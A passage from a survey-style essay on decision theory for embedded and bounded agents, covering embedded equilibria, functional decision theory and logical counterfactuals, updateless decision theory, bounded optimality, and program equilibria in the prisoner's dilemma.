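Both outcomes are examples of what Meulemans and colleagues call a "subjective embedded equilibrium". In this equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best one given its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions are linked to other agents' actions, and those beliefs correctly predict what actually happens. Agents with the two grains converge to an approximate version of this equilibrium in infinitely repeated games, as long as they know their own payoffs and can see everyone's actions.

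This generalizes a result by the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer. In 1993 they proved that Cartesian Bayesian players with a grain of truth approach a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only its own policy. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. An embedded agent that starts with no beliefs linking its own policy to those of others behaves as Kalai and Lehrer's players do.

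Meulemans and colleagues also define a stricter "embedded equilibrium". Here the agents must agree on how to infer what an unexpected action would imply about the others, and the true rewards and policies must justify their choices. Agents in repeated games approach this equilibrium if they all start from the same prior over universes.

The guarantees become much weaker when agents have to learn what is rewarded or cannot see everything that others do. The agents still converge to a version of the subjective equilibrium that allows for private information, but this condition excludes almost nothing. For any set of deterministic policies, however bad, some beliefs make them an equilibrium. For example, an agent convinced that any departure from its routine will lead to disaster never tries one, so it never finds out that it is wrong.

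Cartesian agents can fall into the same trap, but Meulemans and colleagues suspect that embedding could make the problem worse. An embedded agent can also believe that merely departing from its routine would be evidence that it lives in a bad universe. Random exploration could correct such beliefs, but it carries its usual risks.

### Embedded but unbounded

The agents that Meulemans and colleagues describe are embedded in the sense that other agents in their world can model, copy and predict them. They have little else in common with Demski and Garrabrant's Emmy, who is smaller than her world and can modify herself. These agents still have a fixed list of actions and percepts and cannot alter their own programs, and no computer could run them.

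Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went much further in 2012. In their most extreme model, the agent is just a set of bits in the memory of the machine that computes its environment. Wyeth and Hutter accept that this model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they are not convinced that a theory with so few assumptions is useful.

The more modest models are still informative because they separate the two idealizations. An agent with a reflective oracle does not need anything like logical induction to estimate the result of a long calculation, because it can ask the oracle how any of its candidate universes would behave. The oracle's answers are arbitrary only for programs that never finish. The agent does not know which universe it is in or which policy it is following, and these are empirical questions. The twins' problem arises even without uncertainty about logic, so a theory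 of bounded reasoning alone would not solve it.

These agents can also avoid asking what would happen if their own program gave an output that it does not give, because they never know for certain which program they are. Each action they consider is compatible with some universe that they think possible. Meulemans and colleagues see this as a way to capture the main insights of FDT without logical counterfactuals. It would not help an agent that had been told its own source code and could work out its output.

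### Is the case for EDT built in?

The agents cooperate because Meulemans and colleagues gave them EDT. The researchers could have given them CDT instead, by letting each agent revise its beliefs about universes after percepts but not after its own actions. The twins would then defect, as causal decision theorists do in the standard version. The universes and the oracle would be the same in both cases, so putting the agent inside its world does not determine what it should do.

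Meulemans and colleagues give two reasons for choosing EDT. The first is that it allows new forms of cooperation, but a causal decision theorist would reject this reason because she denies that cooperating with a twin is rational. The second is that current AI models estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily represent interventions. This is a practical reason to study EDT agents, but it does not show that they choose well.

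Later they offer a more principled argument. They accept CDT for an agent that is separate from the system it models, because its actions then intervene on that system from outside. An embedded agent's choice is part of the natural course of events, so they think treating it as an intervention is artificial and makes the agent's predictions less accurate. A causal decision theorist can agree about the predictions and use her own choice as evidence of what her twin will do. She denies only that this evidence gives her a reason to cooperate.

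The definition of equilibrium also leaves room for either answer. Suppose that two agents play a single round and are certain that both will cooperate. To work out what defection would imply, Meulemans and colleagues start with a small probability ε of defection and let it shrink to zero. If all of ε belongs to the case where both defect, then

P(other defects | I defect) = ε / ε = 1

and cooperation is the better choice. But if all of ε belongs to the case where only the agent itself defects, the same calculation implies that the other would still cooperate, and the agent should defect. These two sets of beliefs agree about everything that happens when both cooperate, so the agents' experience cannot determine which is right.

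A Cartesian agent can cooperate too, if its hypotheses include an environment in which the other player's move automatically copies its own. If it gives this environment the same prior probability that the embedded agent gives to having a copy, it starts cooperating under the same conditions. It cooperates because it falsely believes that its action causes the other player's. Meulemans and colleagues reply that such an environment is an ad hoc hypothesis. They argue that a universe with two copies of one agent is simpler than a universe with two different agents, and so deserves a higher prior probability.

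A theorem supports this by showing that any prior that weights universes by the length of their programs will link some agents to their environments, and that the link can be arbitrarily strong. If describing a policy takes 100 bits, describing two copies of it takes little more than 100, while describing two unrelated policies of that length takes about 200. But there are vastly more pairs of unrelated policies than pairs of copies. The theorem shows that a simplicity prior gives weight to similarity between agents, but not that the prior probability of a copy is high enough for the twins in the repeated game to cooperate.

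## Can a decision theory use suppositions that are logically impossible?

To compare her options, an agent who follows functional decision theory (FDT) has to suppose that her decision procedure gives an output it does not give. This supposition is mathematically false, like the equation 6288 + 1048 = 7337, so it is true in no possible world. Philosophers call "if" sentences that begin with such a supposition "counterpossibles", and researchers in agent foundations usually call them "logical counterfactuals".

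Some counterpossibles seem sensible. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, use the open question of whether P equals NP (roughly, whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve). If P equalled NP, much of the encryption on the internet would fail, and this seems true even if someone proves that P does not equal NP. Formal logic can't explain why, because everything follows from a contradiction, including that the encryption would remain secure. Lewis's standard account of counterfactuals doesn't help either, since it counts every counterfactual with an impossible "if" clause as trivially true, and FDT needs some of them to be true and others false.

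### Subjunctive dependence

Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, their behaviour "subjunctively depends" on that function. They distinguish this from sharing a cause. Humans and aliens on opposite sides of the universe might each invent arithmetic and build a calculator, and the two calculators would give the same answers despite having no common history.

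Functional decision theory treats causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe in Paris copies whatever a calculator displays, her notes depend on the display both causally and subjunctively. But if her calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, neither colour depends on the other. If the scribe had bought a green calculator, the one in Tokyo would still be pink.

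FDT's formula is the same as that of causal decision theory (CDT), except that Pearl's do-operator applies to a different variable:

- CDT: choose the a that maximizes E[U | do(my act = a)]
- FDT: choose the a that maximizes E[U | do(the output of my procedure = a)]

In Newcomb's problem, FDT's graph has arrows from the procedure's output to both the agent's act and the prediction, and an arrow from the prediction to the opaque box. The agent calculates as follows:

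1. Set the output to "one box". She then takes one box, and the opaque box is full with probability 0.99. This is worth $990,000.
2. Set the output to "both boxes". She then takes both, and the opaque box is full with probability 0.01. This is worth $11,000.

An agent who has reasoned this way is almost certain that she will take one box and that it contains the million. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this does not give her a reason to take both, because she would still evaluate two-boxing by supposing that her procedure had a different output, and on that supposition the box is probably empty.

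The calculation is easy because it starts with a completed graph. Yudkowsky and Soares would have liked an operator that takes any logical sentence and determines what would follow if it were true, but they do not know how to define one. They therefore require the graph as an input, and describe inferring such graphs from observation and experiment as perhaps the largest open problem for functional decision theory (FDT).

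### If arithmetic were different

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2019) tries to imagine the closest world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Because the laws of nature rely on mathematics, that world would have radically different laws, and perhaps no atoms. If an agent's alternatives all lie in worlds like this, she can't use them to compare taking one box with taking two. Until someone explains which impossible worlds matter, MacAskill considers functional decision theory (FDT) a "promissory note" and not yet a new decision theory.

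Schwarz raises a related problem in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Mathematicians often refute a claim by supposing it, as when they suppose that there is a largest prime and derive a contradiction. In such proofs they accept whatever follows from the supposition, and everything follows from a contradiction. If FDT's suppositions worked the same way, FDT would imply that, had the agent's procedure recommended two boxes, the opaque box would be empty and would also contain a million dollars and a round square.

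The agent could avoid this by not drawing all the consequences, but then her beliefs are no longer ordinary probabilities. She presumably remains certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic while she makes the supposition. Those axioms entail what her procedure really outputs, so when she supposes a different output, she is certain that something they entail is false. Demski replies that logical induction already provides sensible probabilities for agents who have not worked out everything that follows from what they know. He adds that this answers only part of the objection, since it does not define the counterfactuals.

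Yudkowsky and Soares consider the difficulty of using logically impossible suppositions "technical rather than philosophical". Mathematicians can reason about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably contradictory. An FDT agent's task is narrower, because she only needs to know how things such as predictions would change if her procedure's output changed.

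The comparison with mathematicians works best for an agent with limited computing power. While deliberating, she does not yet know her procedure's output, just as a mathematician does not yet know whether a conjecture is true. A logically omniscient agent that knew its own program would already know its output, so supposing a different output would be like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is 7337.

Even an agent with a good method for handling logically impossible suppositions would have to decide how much else to change when she makes one. Schwarz imagines that FDT recommends B in one problem and B′ in another. If the agent supposes that FDT recommends A in the first problem, she has to decide whether it still recommends B′ in the second. If she can't assume that it does, she might choose an act in one problem because of the benefits of a different act in another.

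### The two calculators

Subjunctive dependence also requires that physical objects compute definite functions, and MacAskill doubts that they do. Suppose that a foreign calculator works like ours, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. When someone enters 6288 + 1048, it displays −7336. It computes a different function from ours if the minus sign means what it means to us, but the same function in a different notation if people there use the sign for positive numbers. MacAskill thinks the physical facts don't settle which description is right. Whether a predictor has run the agent's algorithm would then also depend on how we interpret the predictor's symbols, and so would FDT's advice.

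This example is weaker than it looks, because anyone who sees one machine's display can work out the other's, whether or not we say that the machines compute the same function. MacAskill's other worry is harder to answer. Most accounts of physical computation imply that a single process runs many algorithms at once. If some part of the US economy had the same structure as the agent's algorithm, then supposing that the algorithm had a different output would also require supposing that the economy was different. Demski agrees that a satisfactory account of physical computation must rule this out, and calls this one of the main obstacles. But he thinks people need such an account anyway, for example to say which physical systems can suffer.

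Many predictors also don't represent the agent's algorithm. Suppose that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, and the predictor looks only at nationality. MacAskill argues that FDT would then treat the link between choice and prediction as a mere correlation and recommend taking both boxes, although one-boxing in Newcomb's problem was a large part of FDT's appeal. Demski is willing to accept this recommendation for some weak predictors. He suggests that FDT and evidential decision theory (EDT) disagree about which problems have the structure that makes one-boxing rational.

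### Supposing that one is a different kind of agent

Schwarz asks why the supposition has to be impossible. The agent could suppose that she is the kind of agent who takes one box. This might have been true, since some possible agents do take one box.

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a similar proposal, in which the agent asks what would happen if she used a different procedure. They object that the predictor studied the procedure she actually uses. For the prediction to change with her act, she would have to imagine that everyone who predicts her real procedure expects it to behave like the other one, which brings back the impossible supposition.

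This objection assumes that the predictor's evidence stays the same. If the agent supposes instead that she was a different kind of agent all along, the predictor would have studied a different agent and reached a different conclusion, without any change in mathematics. But in the twin case, supposing that she is a cooperative kind of agent does not imply that her twin is one too, unless she also holds fixed that they are twins. Schwarz's proposal removes the impossibility, but the agent still has to know what else to change in her supposition.

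*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) helps to show where FDT needs logical counterfactuals. The paper adds a variable to the causal graph to represent the agent's decision rule, which determines how she responds to what she observes. The updateless theories below evaluate whole rules from the agent's prior, even when both boxes are transparent and she can see the money.

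| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

Updateless CDT takes one box in Newcomb's problem without any impossible suppositions, because the agent's rule physically influences the prediction. It differs from FDT only in the twin case. If two machines compile the same source code, an engineer could alter the result on one without affecting the other. CDT considers this kind of change, while FDT considers a change in how the code compiles everywhere.

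MacDermott and colleagues also ask how an agent could learn what she needs to know to apply each theory. For EDT, she can record what similar agents choose and what they get. For CDT, she can randomly assign acts to similar agents in an experiment, as long as the predictor can't foresee the assignments. No known observation or experiment would reveal what follows from a change in a logical fact, which MacDermott and colleagues call FDT's "epistemic problem". They suggest updateless EDT as a probable substitute, because it seems to disagree with FDT only in problems that philosophers regard as questionably defined, such as the smoking lesion.

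### Do CDT and EDT have the same problem?

Demski replied to MacAskill that the difficulty of defining logical counterfactuals is serious enough to defeat FDT if other theories can avoid it, but he doubted that they can. One of his arguments was that physics is mathematics, so a supposition about what would physically happen is ultimately a supposition about mathematics. A commenter objected that physicists can describe a system by its state and the rules for how that state changes, then alter the state at one moment and run the rules forward. The alteration breaks the laws of physics, but the result is well defined. Demski agreed and withdrew the argument.

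His other points do not depend on it. An evidential decision theorist who can deduce her own act faces the 0/0 problem, so she also needs a way to evaluate acts she knows she will not perform. CDT takes its causal graph for granted, much as FDT does. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* argues that FDT is no less formal than versions of CDT that treat causal counterfactuals as self-evident. Demski suspects that a robot playing repeatedly against an exact copy of itself would more easily learn that it controls the copy than that the two are causally independent.

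These replies show that CDT and EDT are also incomplete, but less so than FDT. Scientists have well-developed methods for testing causal claims, and in most decisions the agent cannot deduce what she will do. FDT needs its missing theory of logically impossible suppositions even for the problems its supporters use to argue for it.

### Using provability

Soares and Fallenstein examine a method that doesn't require drawing a graph. The agent goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, and for each outcome it goes through its acts. It performs the first act for which it can prove "if I do this, I get that outcome". In a twin prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the agent finds no proof that either act leads to 3. Because its twin runs the same program, it can then prove that cooperating leads to 2, so it cooperates. The agent never has to locate its twin, since the proof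 does this implicitly.

The same method gives wrong answers when it evaluates another agent's options. Suppose the acts High, Medium and Low are worth 3, 2 and 1, and another program always chooses Low. The axioms prove that this program does not choose Medium, so "if it chooses Medium, it gets 3" is automatically true. If the method checks Medium before High, it returns Medium as the program's best option.

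An agent that uses the method to make its own choice has some protection against this. In the five-and-ten problem, suppose the agent could prove "if I take the five, I get $10". It would then take the five and get $5, so the proved statement would be false. Since the axioms of arithmetic prove only truths, there is no such proof. There is a proof that taking the ten leads to $10, so the agent takes the ten.

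Modal UDT expresses this method in provability logic, a formal language for statements about what a set of axioms can prove. A computer can evaluate these statements, so researchers can calculate what modal UDT would do in a particular problem. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues had earlier used the same logic in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) to design programs that read each other's source code. These programs can cooperate with programs that are not exact copies of themselves, and never cooperate with one that defects.

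A modal UDT agent is deterministic, but it has several options in the sense that its axioms don't prove that it will reject any of them. If the outcome of a problem provably depends only on what the agent does, modal UDT gets the best available outcome as long as its axioms are strong enough. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* explains that adding a sufficiently strong statement that the axioms are consistent makes them strong enough. But for any fixed set of axioms, there is a problem of this kind in which the agent fails.

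These possibilities can also be strange. One version of modal UDT includes the chicken rule, so it immediately performs any act it can prove it won't perform. The agent can then take an option it actually rejects only in a world where there is a proof that it won't take that option, and no such proof exists in reality. An agent that judges its options by worlds like these may reject a good option, as it does in the Troll Bridge problem.

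### Using uncertainty

Another substitute is for the agent to treat its own output as something it is uncertain about. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, point out that if an agent does not yet know its policy, "my policy is to do *a* in this situation" is not a contradiction from its point of view. The agent can calculate its expected utility given that sentence, even if the sentence turns out to be false. A logical inductor can supply the probabilities.

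Such an agent resembles an evidential decision theorist and sometimes agrees with FDT, but its probabilities don't determine what it should hold fixed. Suppose you guess heads and a coin lands tails. If you hold the coin's result fixed, you conclude that the coin would still have landed tails if you had guessed tails. If you instead hold fixed that your guess was wrong, you conclude that the coin would have landed heads. We know the first answer is right because we have a causal model of coins and guesses. Logical induction gives probabilities for combinations of mathematical facts, but no model of which facts depend on which.

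### Counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi

Updateless decision theory (UDT) has a further problem with logic. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009) illustrates it by replacing the coin in his earlier counterfactual mugging example with the ten-thousandth digit of pi. If the digit is even, a reliable predictor asks the agent for $100. If it is odd, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, provided the agent would have handed over the $100 had the digit been even.

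An agent that has not calculated the digit can give each case a probability of ½. A policy of paying is then worth $4,950 on average, as with a coin. A logically omniscient agent would give one of the cases a probability of 1 before making any observation. If the digit is even, it expects the policy of paying to lose $100, so it refuses even if it follows UDT. Only an agent that is uncertain about logic therefore has a reason to treat the digit like the coin.

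*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* discusses a harder version from Wei Dai, in which the agent must design its decision procedure now but can calculate the digit before it pays. If the agent now considers odd and even equally likely, it seems to want a procedure that pays despite having a proof that the digit is even. A commenter on the same post objects that the problem is not well defined. If the digit is odd, the predictor has to determine what the agent would have done after checking that it was even, but a correct check would have shown that it was odd.

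The predictor could answer by running a copy of the agent altered to calculate the wrong digit. An agent that has just calculated "even" could not then tell whether it was the original or the altered copy. This uncertainty is about an ordinary fact, so the problem would no longer be purely about logic.

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport use a biased coin to show why the predictor's method matters. The agent is asked to pay $10 on heads and can win $100 on tails. It does not know the bias, but sees some practice tosses first. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after seeing those same tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the probability p of heads and pay if −10p + 100(1 − p) is positive, that is, if p is below 10/11. If the predictor averages over every series of practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore the tosses and always pay. Demski, Hsia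 and Rapoport want an agent to treat the results of its own thinking in the same way and ignore them only when it has a good reason.

### Why it is harder to ignore a calculation

An updateless agent that sees a coin land can go back to the prior it had before the toss, but an agent that calculates a digit may have no suitable prior to go back to. A logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, because it has done very little computation, and its later beliefs already include the digit.

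One idea was to use a "universal inductor", a relative of the logical inductor that receives no theorems. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* explains why this does not work. A short program can generate all the digits of pi, but a sequence that matches pi for a long time and then departs from it needs a longer program. A powerful inductor that favours short descriptions will therefore predict the true digits, even if it isn't told that they come from pi. *Open problem: thin logical priors* poses the problem of finding a computable prior that gives sensible answers about decisions but "only knows a fixed set of logical facts".

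It is also unclear what to count as an observation. A coin toss gives the agent a new fact from a known list of possibilities, while thinking changes its beliefs without any fact from outside. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport propose treating the agent's entire state of belief as the observation. But a sentence describing all of a logical inductor's current probabilities is much longer than any sentence it currently assigns a probability to. The three researchers credit Sam Eisenstat with an unpublished modification that solves this size problem, though it does not yet give sensible beliefs about what follows from each policy.

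Garrabrant thinks the issue matters well beyond puzzles about pi. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, he compares it to keeping secrets. Someone with nothing to hide may refuse to answer questions, even though refusing does her some social harm, so that her refusals reveal nothing when she does have a secret. To act this way, she must give weight to a situation she knows she is not in. An agent that cannot do this for logical facts will want to commit to a course of action before it learns those facts.

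But it is not obvious that an agent should always do so. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski 2024) describes a predictor who returns every week and asks for another $100 based on the same coin toss. UDT recommends paying forever, because the trade is equally good according to the agent's prior each time. After 100 weeks, the agent has paid $10,000 for the sake of a world it knows is not real. Demski expects readers to feel even more uneasy if a digit of pi replaces the coin toss.

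He connects this unease with a conflict between being updateless and learning. Suppose the agent's prior gives a 50% chance to a world of lizards who richly reward anyone who would refuse to pay on Earth. An agent following UDT then refuses to pay on Earth, even after learning that there are no lizards. An agent needs a broad prior to learn about an unfamiliar world, and a broad prior will contain many such possibilities. Demski favours a compromise in which the agent eventually stops giving weight to them, though it may then sometimes wish it had bound itself earlier.

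### Recent work

The main gaps were still open in 2025. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport proved that, under strong assumptions, an agent that follows UDT has no incentive to change its own decision procedure, but their theorems don't cover agents that are uncertain about the results of calculations. They describe an earlier version of UDT that Demski and Martín Soto built on logical induction as "not a very good one". In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai observes that UDT looked like a clearer advance in its early days, before anyone knew how long its problems would remain open.

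Some researchers now try to avoid logical counterfactuals, including Meulemans and colleagues in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) builds a new theory from structural equation models, a standard tool for studying causes. In this theory, agents maximize the utility they would get according to their own model of what would happen if they acted differently.

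Logicians also study counterpossibles for their own sake, as in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026). One established approach adds impossible worlds to the possible ones and ranks them all by similarity to the actual world. This can make some counterpossibles true and others false, but using it in FDT would still require a reason to rank a world where the prediction changes with the agent's output as closer to the actual world than one where the prediction stays the same.

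## What theories of choice for limited agents already exist?

Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1953), which appeared a year before Savage's book, described how an organism with limited computational ability might choose. Economists, computer scientists and philosophers have since built many theories of such bounded agents. But an agent can be bounded without being embedded, and most of these theories don't cover cases involving copies of the agent or predictors of its choices.

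### Good enough

Simon's agents "satisfice", meaning that they set an aspiration level and take the first option that meets it. Suppose someone is selling a car. Offers arrive one at a time, each equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $10,000, and waiting for the next one costs $200. If the seller has an offer of *a* dollars, one more offer improves on it by (10,000 − *a*)²/20,000 dollars on average. This equals the $200 cost of waiting when *a* is 8,000, so she should set her aspiration level at $8,000 and take the first offer that meets it.

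Russell and Subramanian point out in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) that theorists can calculate the best aspiration level for some problems, including this one. But such calculations only adjust one number in a fixed design, and Simon's work did not lead to a general account of how a limited agent ought to work.

I. J. Good, who had earlier proposed probabilities that change as a person thinks, suggested a more general standard in 1971. He called the ordinary maximization of expected utility "Type I" rationality, and maximization that also takes into account the time and effort of deliberating "Type II" rationality. This deals with Savage's complaint about betting on a remote digit of pi, because a Type II agent will guess the digit if the prize isn't worth the effort of calculating it.

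The difficulty is knowing which thoughts are worth the time they take. On Russell and Subramanian's reading, a Type II chess program carries out whichever analysis leads to the best move, of those it could finish in time. Finding that analysis may take far more work than carrying it out. Good proposed a fairly simple rule for chess programs, but it is far from optimal. Russell and Subramanian allow that Good may have meant something broader.

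### The best program for a given machine

Their own proposal, "bounded optimality", applies to programs instead of single decisions. Let L be the set of programs that a machine M can run, and let V(l, M, E) be the expected utility of running program l on that machine in environment E. A bounded-optimal agent runs

l* = the program l in L with the highest V(l, M, E)

A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold any one of 2^67,108,864 different programs. Some of them play legal chess, and at least one does best against a given group of grandmasters under tournament rules. Nobody knows which one, but the computer can run it, whereas no real computer can play perfect chess within the time limit.

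When delay makes the outcome worse, the best program may be a crude one. Suppose a computer plans a delivery route while the driver waits, and each minute of waiting reduces the value of the outcome by 1 unit.

| Method | Value of the route | Minutes | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Rule of thumb | 90 | 2 | 88 |
| First route on the list | 50 | 0 | 50 |

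The rule of thumb is the better choice, even though it finds a worse route than the exact method. Russell and Subramanian prove that when each unit of time lowers the value of a result by a fixed amount and the machine can only run ready-made methods in sequence, the best program always runs a single method, the one whose result is worth the most after subtracting the value lost to time.

An unpredictable deadline can also make a less accurate method the better choice. In one of their examples, three methods take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and produce answers worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any time in the next 10 seconds. The 7-second method finishes in time with probability 0.3, so its expected value on its own is 0.21. The 5-second method finishes in time with probability 0.5, so its expected value is 0.25.

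Running several methods in sequence can do better still. Russell and Subramanian simulated a mail sorter that reads addresses with neural networks. Slower networks are more accurate, but the next letter arrives at an unpredictable time. At the best setting, about six letters a minute, a well-chosen sequence of networks did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware.

The agent in these definitions is bounded, but what happens next in the environment depends only on the environment's present state and the agent's action. Nothing in the environment can read, copy or otherwise respond to the agent's code, so two programs that always act alike get identical results.

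### Deciding how to decide

If thinking takes time and effort, an agent has to decide how much of it to do, and that decision takes thought too. *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman 1991) illustrates this regress with a choice between $100 and a prize worth $200 if a certain 500-digit number is not prime and nothing if it is. The agent could test the number, but it may not know how long the test will take or whether its calculator can handle a number that long. It could buy a book of algorithms, but it would first have to decide whether the book is worth buying. Economists who assume that a limited agent picks the best method of deciding seem to contradict themselves, since an agent that cannot pick the best action may not be able to pick the best method either.

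Lipman's solution is to expand the list of options until there is nothing left to add:

1. Start with the agent's actions and its uncertainty about them.
2. Add every procedure it could use to reduce that uncertainty.
3. Include its uncertainty about these procedures, then add procedures for reducing that too, and so on.

Infinitely many rounds may still not be enough, because a procedure might investigate something from round one, then something from round two, and so on without end. No finite round contains this procedure, so Lipman adds it after all of them and keeps going. He proves that a long enough series of rounds produces a complete list, provided that there is a limit on how many kinds of uncertainty a single computation can draw on. The complete list includes every way the agent could think further, and the agent has some opinion about everything on it. The agent can then choose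 whatever looks best to it, even if its opinions are badly wrong.

This shows that the economists' assumption is consistent. It doesn't help an agent decide when to stop thinking, because the construction is done by the economist and the proof doesn't show how to find the list. Lipman also observes that no procedure can resolve the uncertainty about itself. A bounded agent therefore has a problem with self-knowledge even when nobody else is modelling it.

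Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by having a designer choose the machine's program, and they do not count the time the designer takes. The machine never has to evaluate whether it is running the right program, but the designer may still have to decide how long to search for a better one.

### Impossible worlds

*Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience* (Lipman, 1999) addresses the other half of Savage's complaint, that the theory requires people to know all of mathematics. In one example, an agent can have $100 or a box, and knows that the box is empty if the 10,000th digit of √2 is a 1 and otherwise contains $200. Suppose the digit is not a 1. Anyone who knows this will take the box, but most people would not know it and might sensibly prefer the $100.

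The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka had suggested representing such ignorance with impossible worlds, in which some mathematical truths are false. Lipman thinks it would be a mistake to add all these worlds to Savage's theory at the start. The agent would have to rank an enormous number of new acts, which is strange to demand of someone with limited abilities. She would also need sensible preferences for a case in which envelope A holds $10 more than B, B holds $10 more than C, and C holds $10 more than A.

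Lipman therefore infers the impossible worlds from the agent's behaviour. The theorist starts with ordinary possible worlds and the agent's preferences after each consistent set of information she might receive. Suppose she takes the box after reading "the box contains $200", but takes the $100 after reading the logically equivalent formula. The theorist then adds an impossible world in which the formula is true and the box is empty.

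Her preferences must meet two main conditions. The first, "representability", is that numbers can represent her ranking of acts after she learns each set of information. The second, "consistency", restricts how she compares sets of information. Roughly, a set I is at least as informative to her as a set J if learning J as well as I makes no difference to her. This relation must be transitive, and I must be at least as informative as J exactly when it is at least as informative as each statement in J. Lipman proves that, given these conditions and one further technical assumption, she chooses like someone who maximizes expected utility over a set of worlds that includes impossible ones.

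Transitivity is a demanding condition, because an agent with a minute to think might be able to deduce J from I, or K from J, but not K from I. Lipman acknowledges that his conditions exclude this kind of reasoning, so they do not fit a chess program with ten seconds per move. They also permit almost any opinion about the digit. Someone who preferred $1 to the box could satisfy them as easily as someone who preferred $100. The theory describes a person who does not know all of logic, but offers little guidance on what she should choose. It also covers only one agent, and Lipman leaves several agents reasoning about each other to later work.

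### Philosophers on non-ideal agents

In *Realistic Decision Theory* (2004), Paul Weirich proposes that a limited agent should maximize utility after making a reasonable effort to correct the mistakes she can. He also evaluates a choice separately from the process that led to it. An investor who sells her shares because of an ominous horoscope may be making the right choice if she also has good evidence of a coming crash, even though she reached her decision in a bad way.

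Adam Morton (2005), reviewing Weirich's *Realistic Decision Theory*, doubts that people can follow these rules. An agent may be unable to tell which of her mistakes she can correct, or what she would have to give up to correct them. Morton suspects Weirich would call such an agent incurably irrational, but thinks she "looks a lot like you and me".

John Pollock's *Thinking about Acting* (2006) is about how to design an agent with limited memory and calculating power. Pollock's agents choose between plans, because the value of an act often depends on what the agent does next. Even someone choosing a paperback at an airport should, in principle, compare plans that include reading it. To keep this manageable, the agent has a rough, incomplete plan for her life and evaluates smaller plans against it. She keeps the life plan for as long as it works well enough, so she optimizes the smaller plans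 carefully but does something like satisficing with the larger one. In his review of the book, Morton objects that an agent who allows for her own limits may end up with harder calculations than an ideal one. He adds that a combination of efficient procedures may not be efficient, and that people make more mistakes when they follow complicated rules.

In psychology, research on "resource rationality" uses an idea close to bounded optimality to explain human biases. Someone who estimates a quantity by adjusting a familiar number may stop while the estimate is still too close to that number. Stopping there can still be the best use of her time if further adjustment would improve the estimate only slightly.

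Weirich and Pollock also considered agents whom others can predict. According to Morton, Weirich discusses cases like Newcomb's problem, where it may be rational to acquire a disposition even though each act it leads to is irrational. Pollock's paper *A resource-bounded agent addresses the Newcomb problem* (2010) argues that the right choice depends on how the predictor makes the prediction, and supports a form of CDT, the view that most philosophers hold.

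### Players that are programs

Game theorists went furthest toward modelling agents that others can read and copy. In a two-part article from 1987 and 1988, Ken Binmore modelled players as computing machines and argued that none of them could be perfectly rational against every opponent. If a machine could read any opponent's program and always predict its move, an opponent could run the same prediction on itself and then do the opposite of what it predicted.

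Players do not need such a machine to cooperate. In a program game, each player submits a program that receives the other player's program as input. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) defines player i's payoff in the prisoner's dilemma as

uᵢ(prog₁(prog₂), prog₂(prog₁))

where prog₁(prog₂) is the move that the first program makes after reading the second. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" in 2004 for a pair of programs such that neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

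The simplest cooperative example is a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, each player gets 2 if both submit this program. If one player submits a different program, the other player's program defects, and the first player gets at most 1. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) notes that several authors described this program before Tennenholtz, the earliest in 1984. Tennenholtz also showed that program equilibria can produce any outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself.

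Cooperation that depends on programs being identical is fragile, since one extra space in the code would end it. The provability-based programs of Barasz and colleagues avoid this by searching for proofs about each other's behaviour. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) studies another approach, in which a program cooperates outright with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but with ε = 0.1 the chain ends after ten steps on average, and both cooperate. With three players, each program has to simulate two others, so with the same ε each simulation starts 1.8 more on average, and the number of simulations can grow without limit.

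The payoffs of these programs do not depend on how much computing time they use. Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, develop a theory of games in which computation lowers a player's payoff, and find that some games then have no Nash equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, suppose that randomizing lowers a player's payoff slightly more than always making the same move. Whatever mixture the other player uses, some fixed move wins at least as much as randomizing and requires less computation, so neither player will randomize in equilibrium. But two fixed moves can't be an equilibrium either, because every fixed move loses to another, as rock does to paper.

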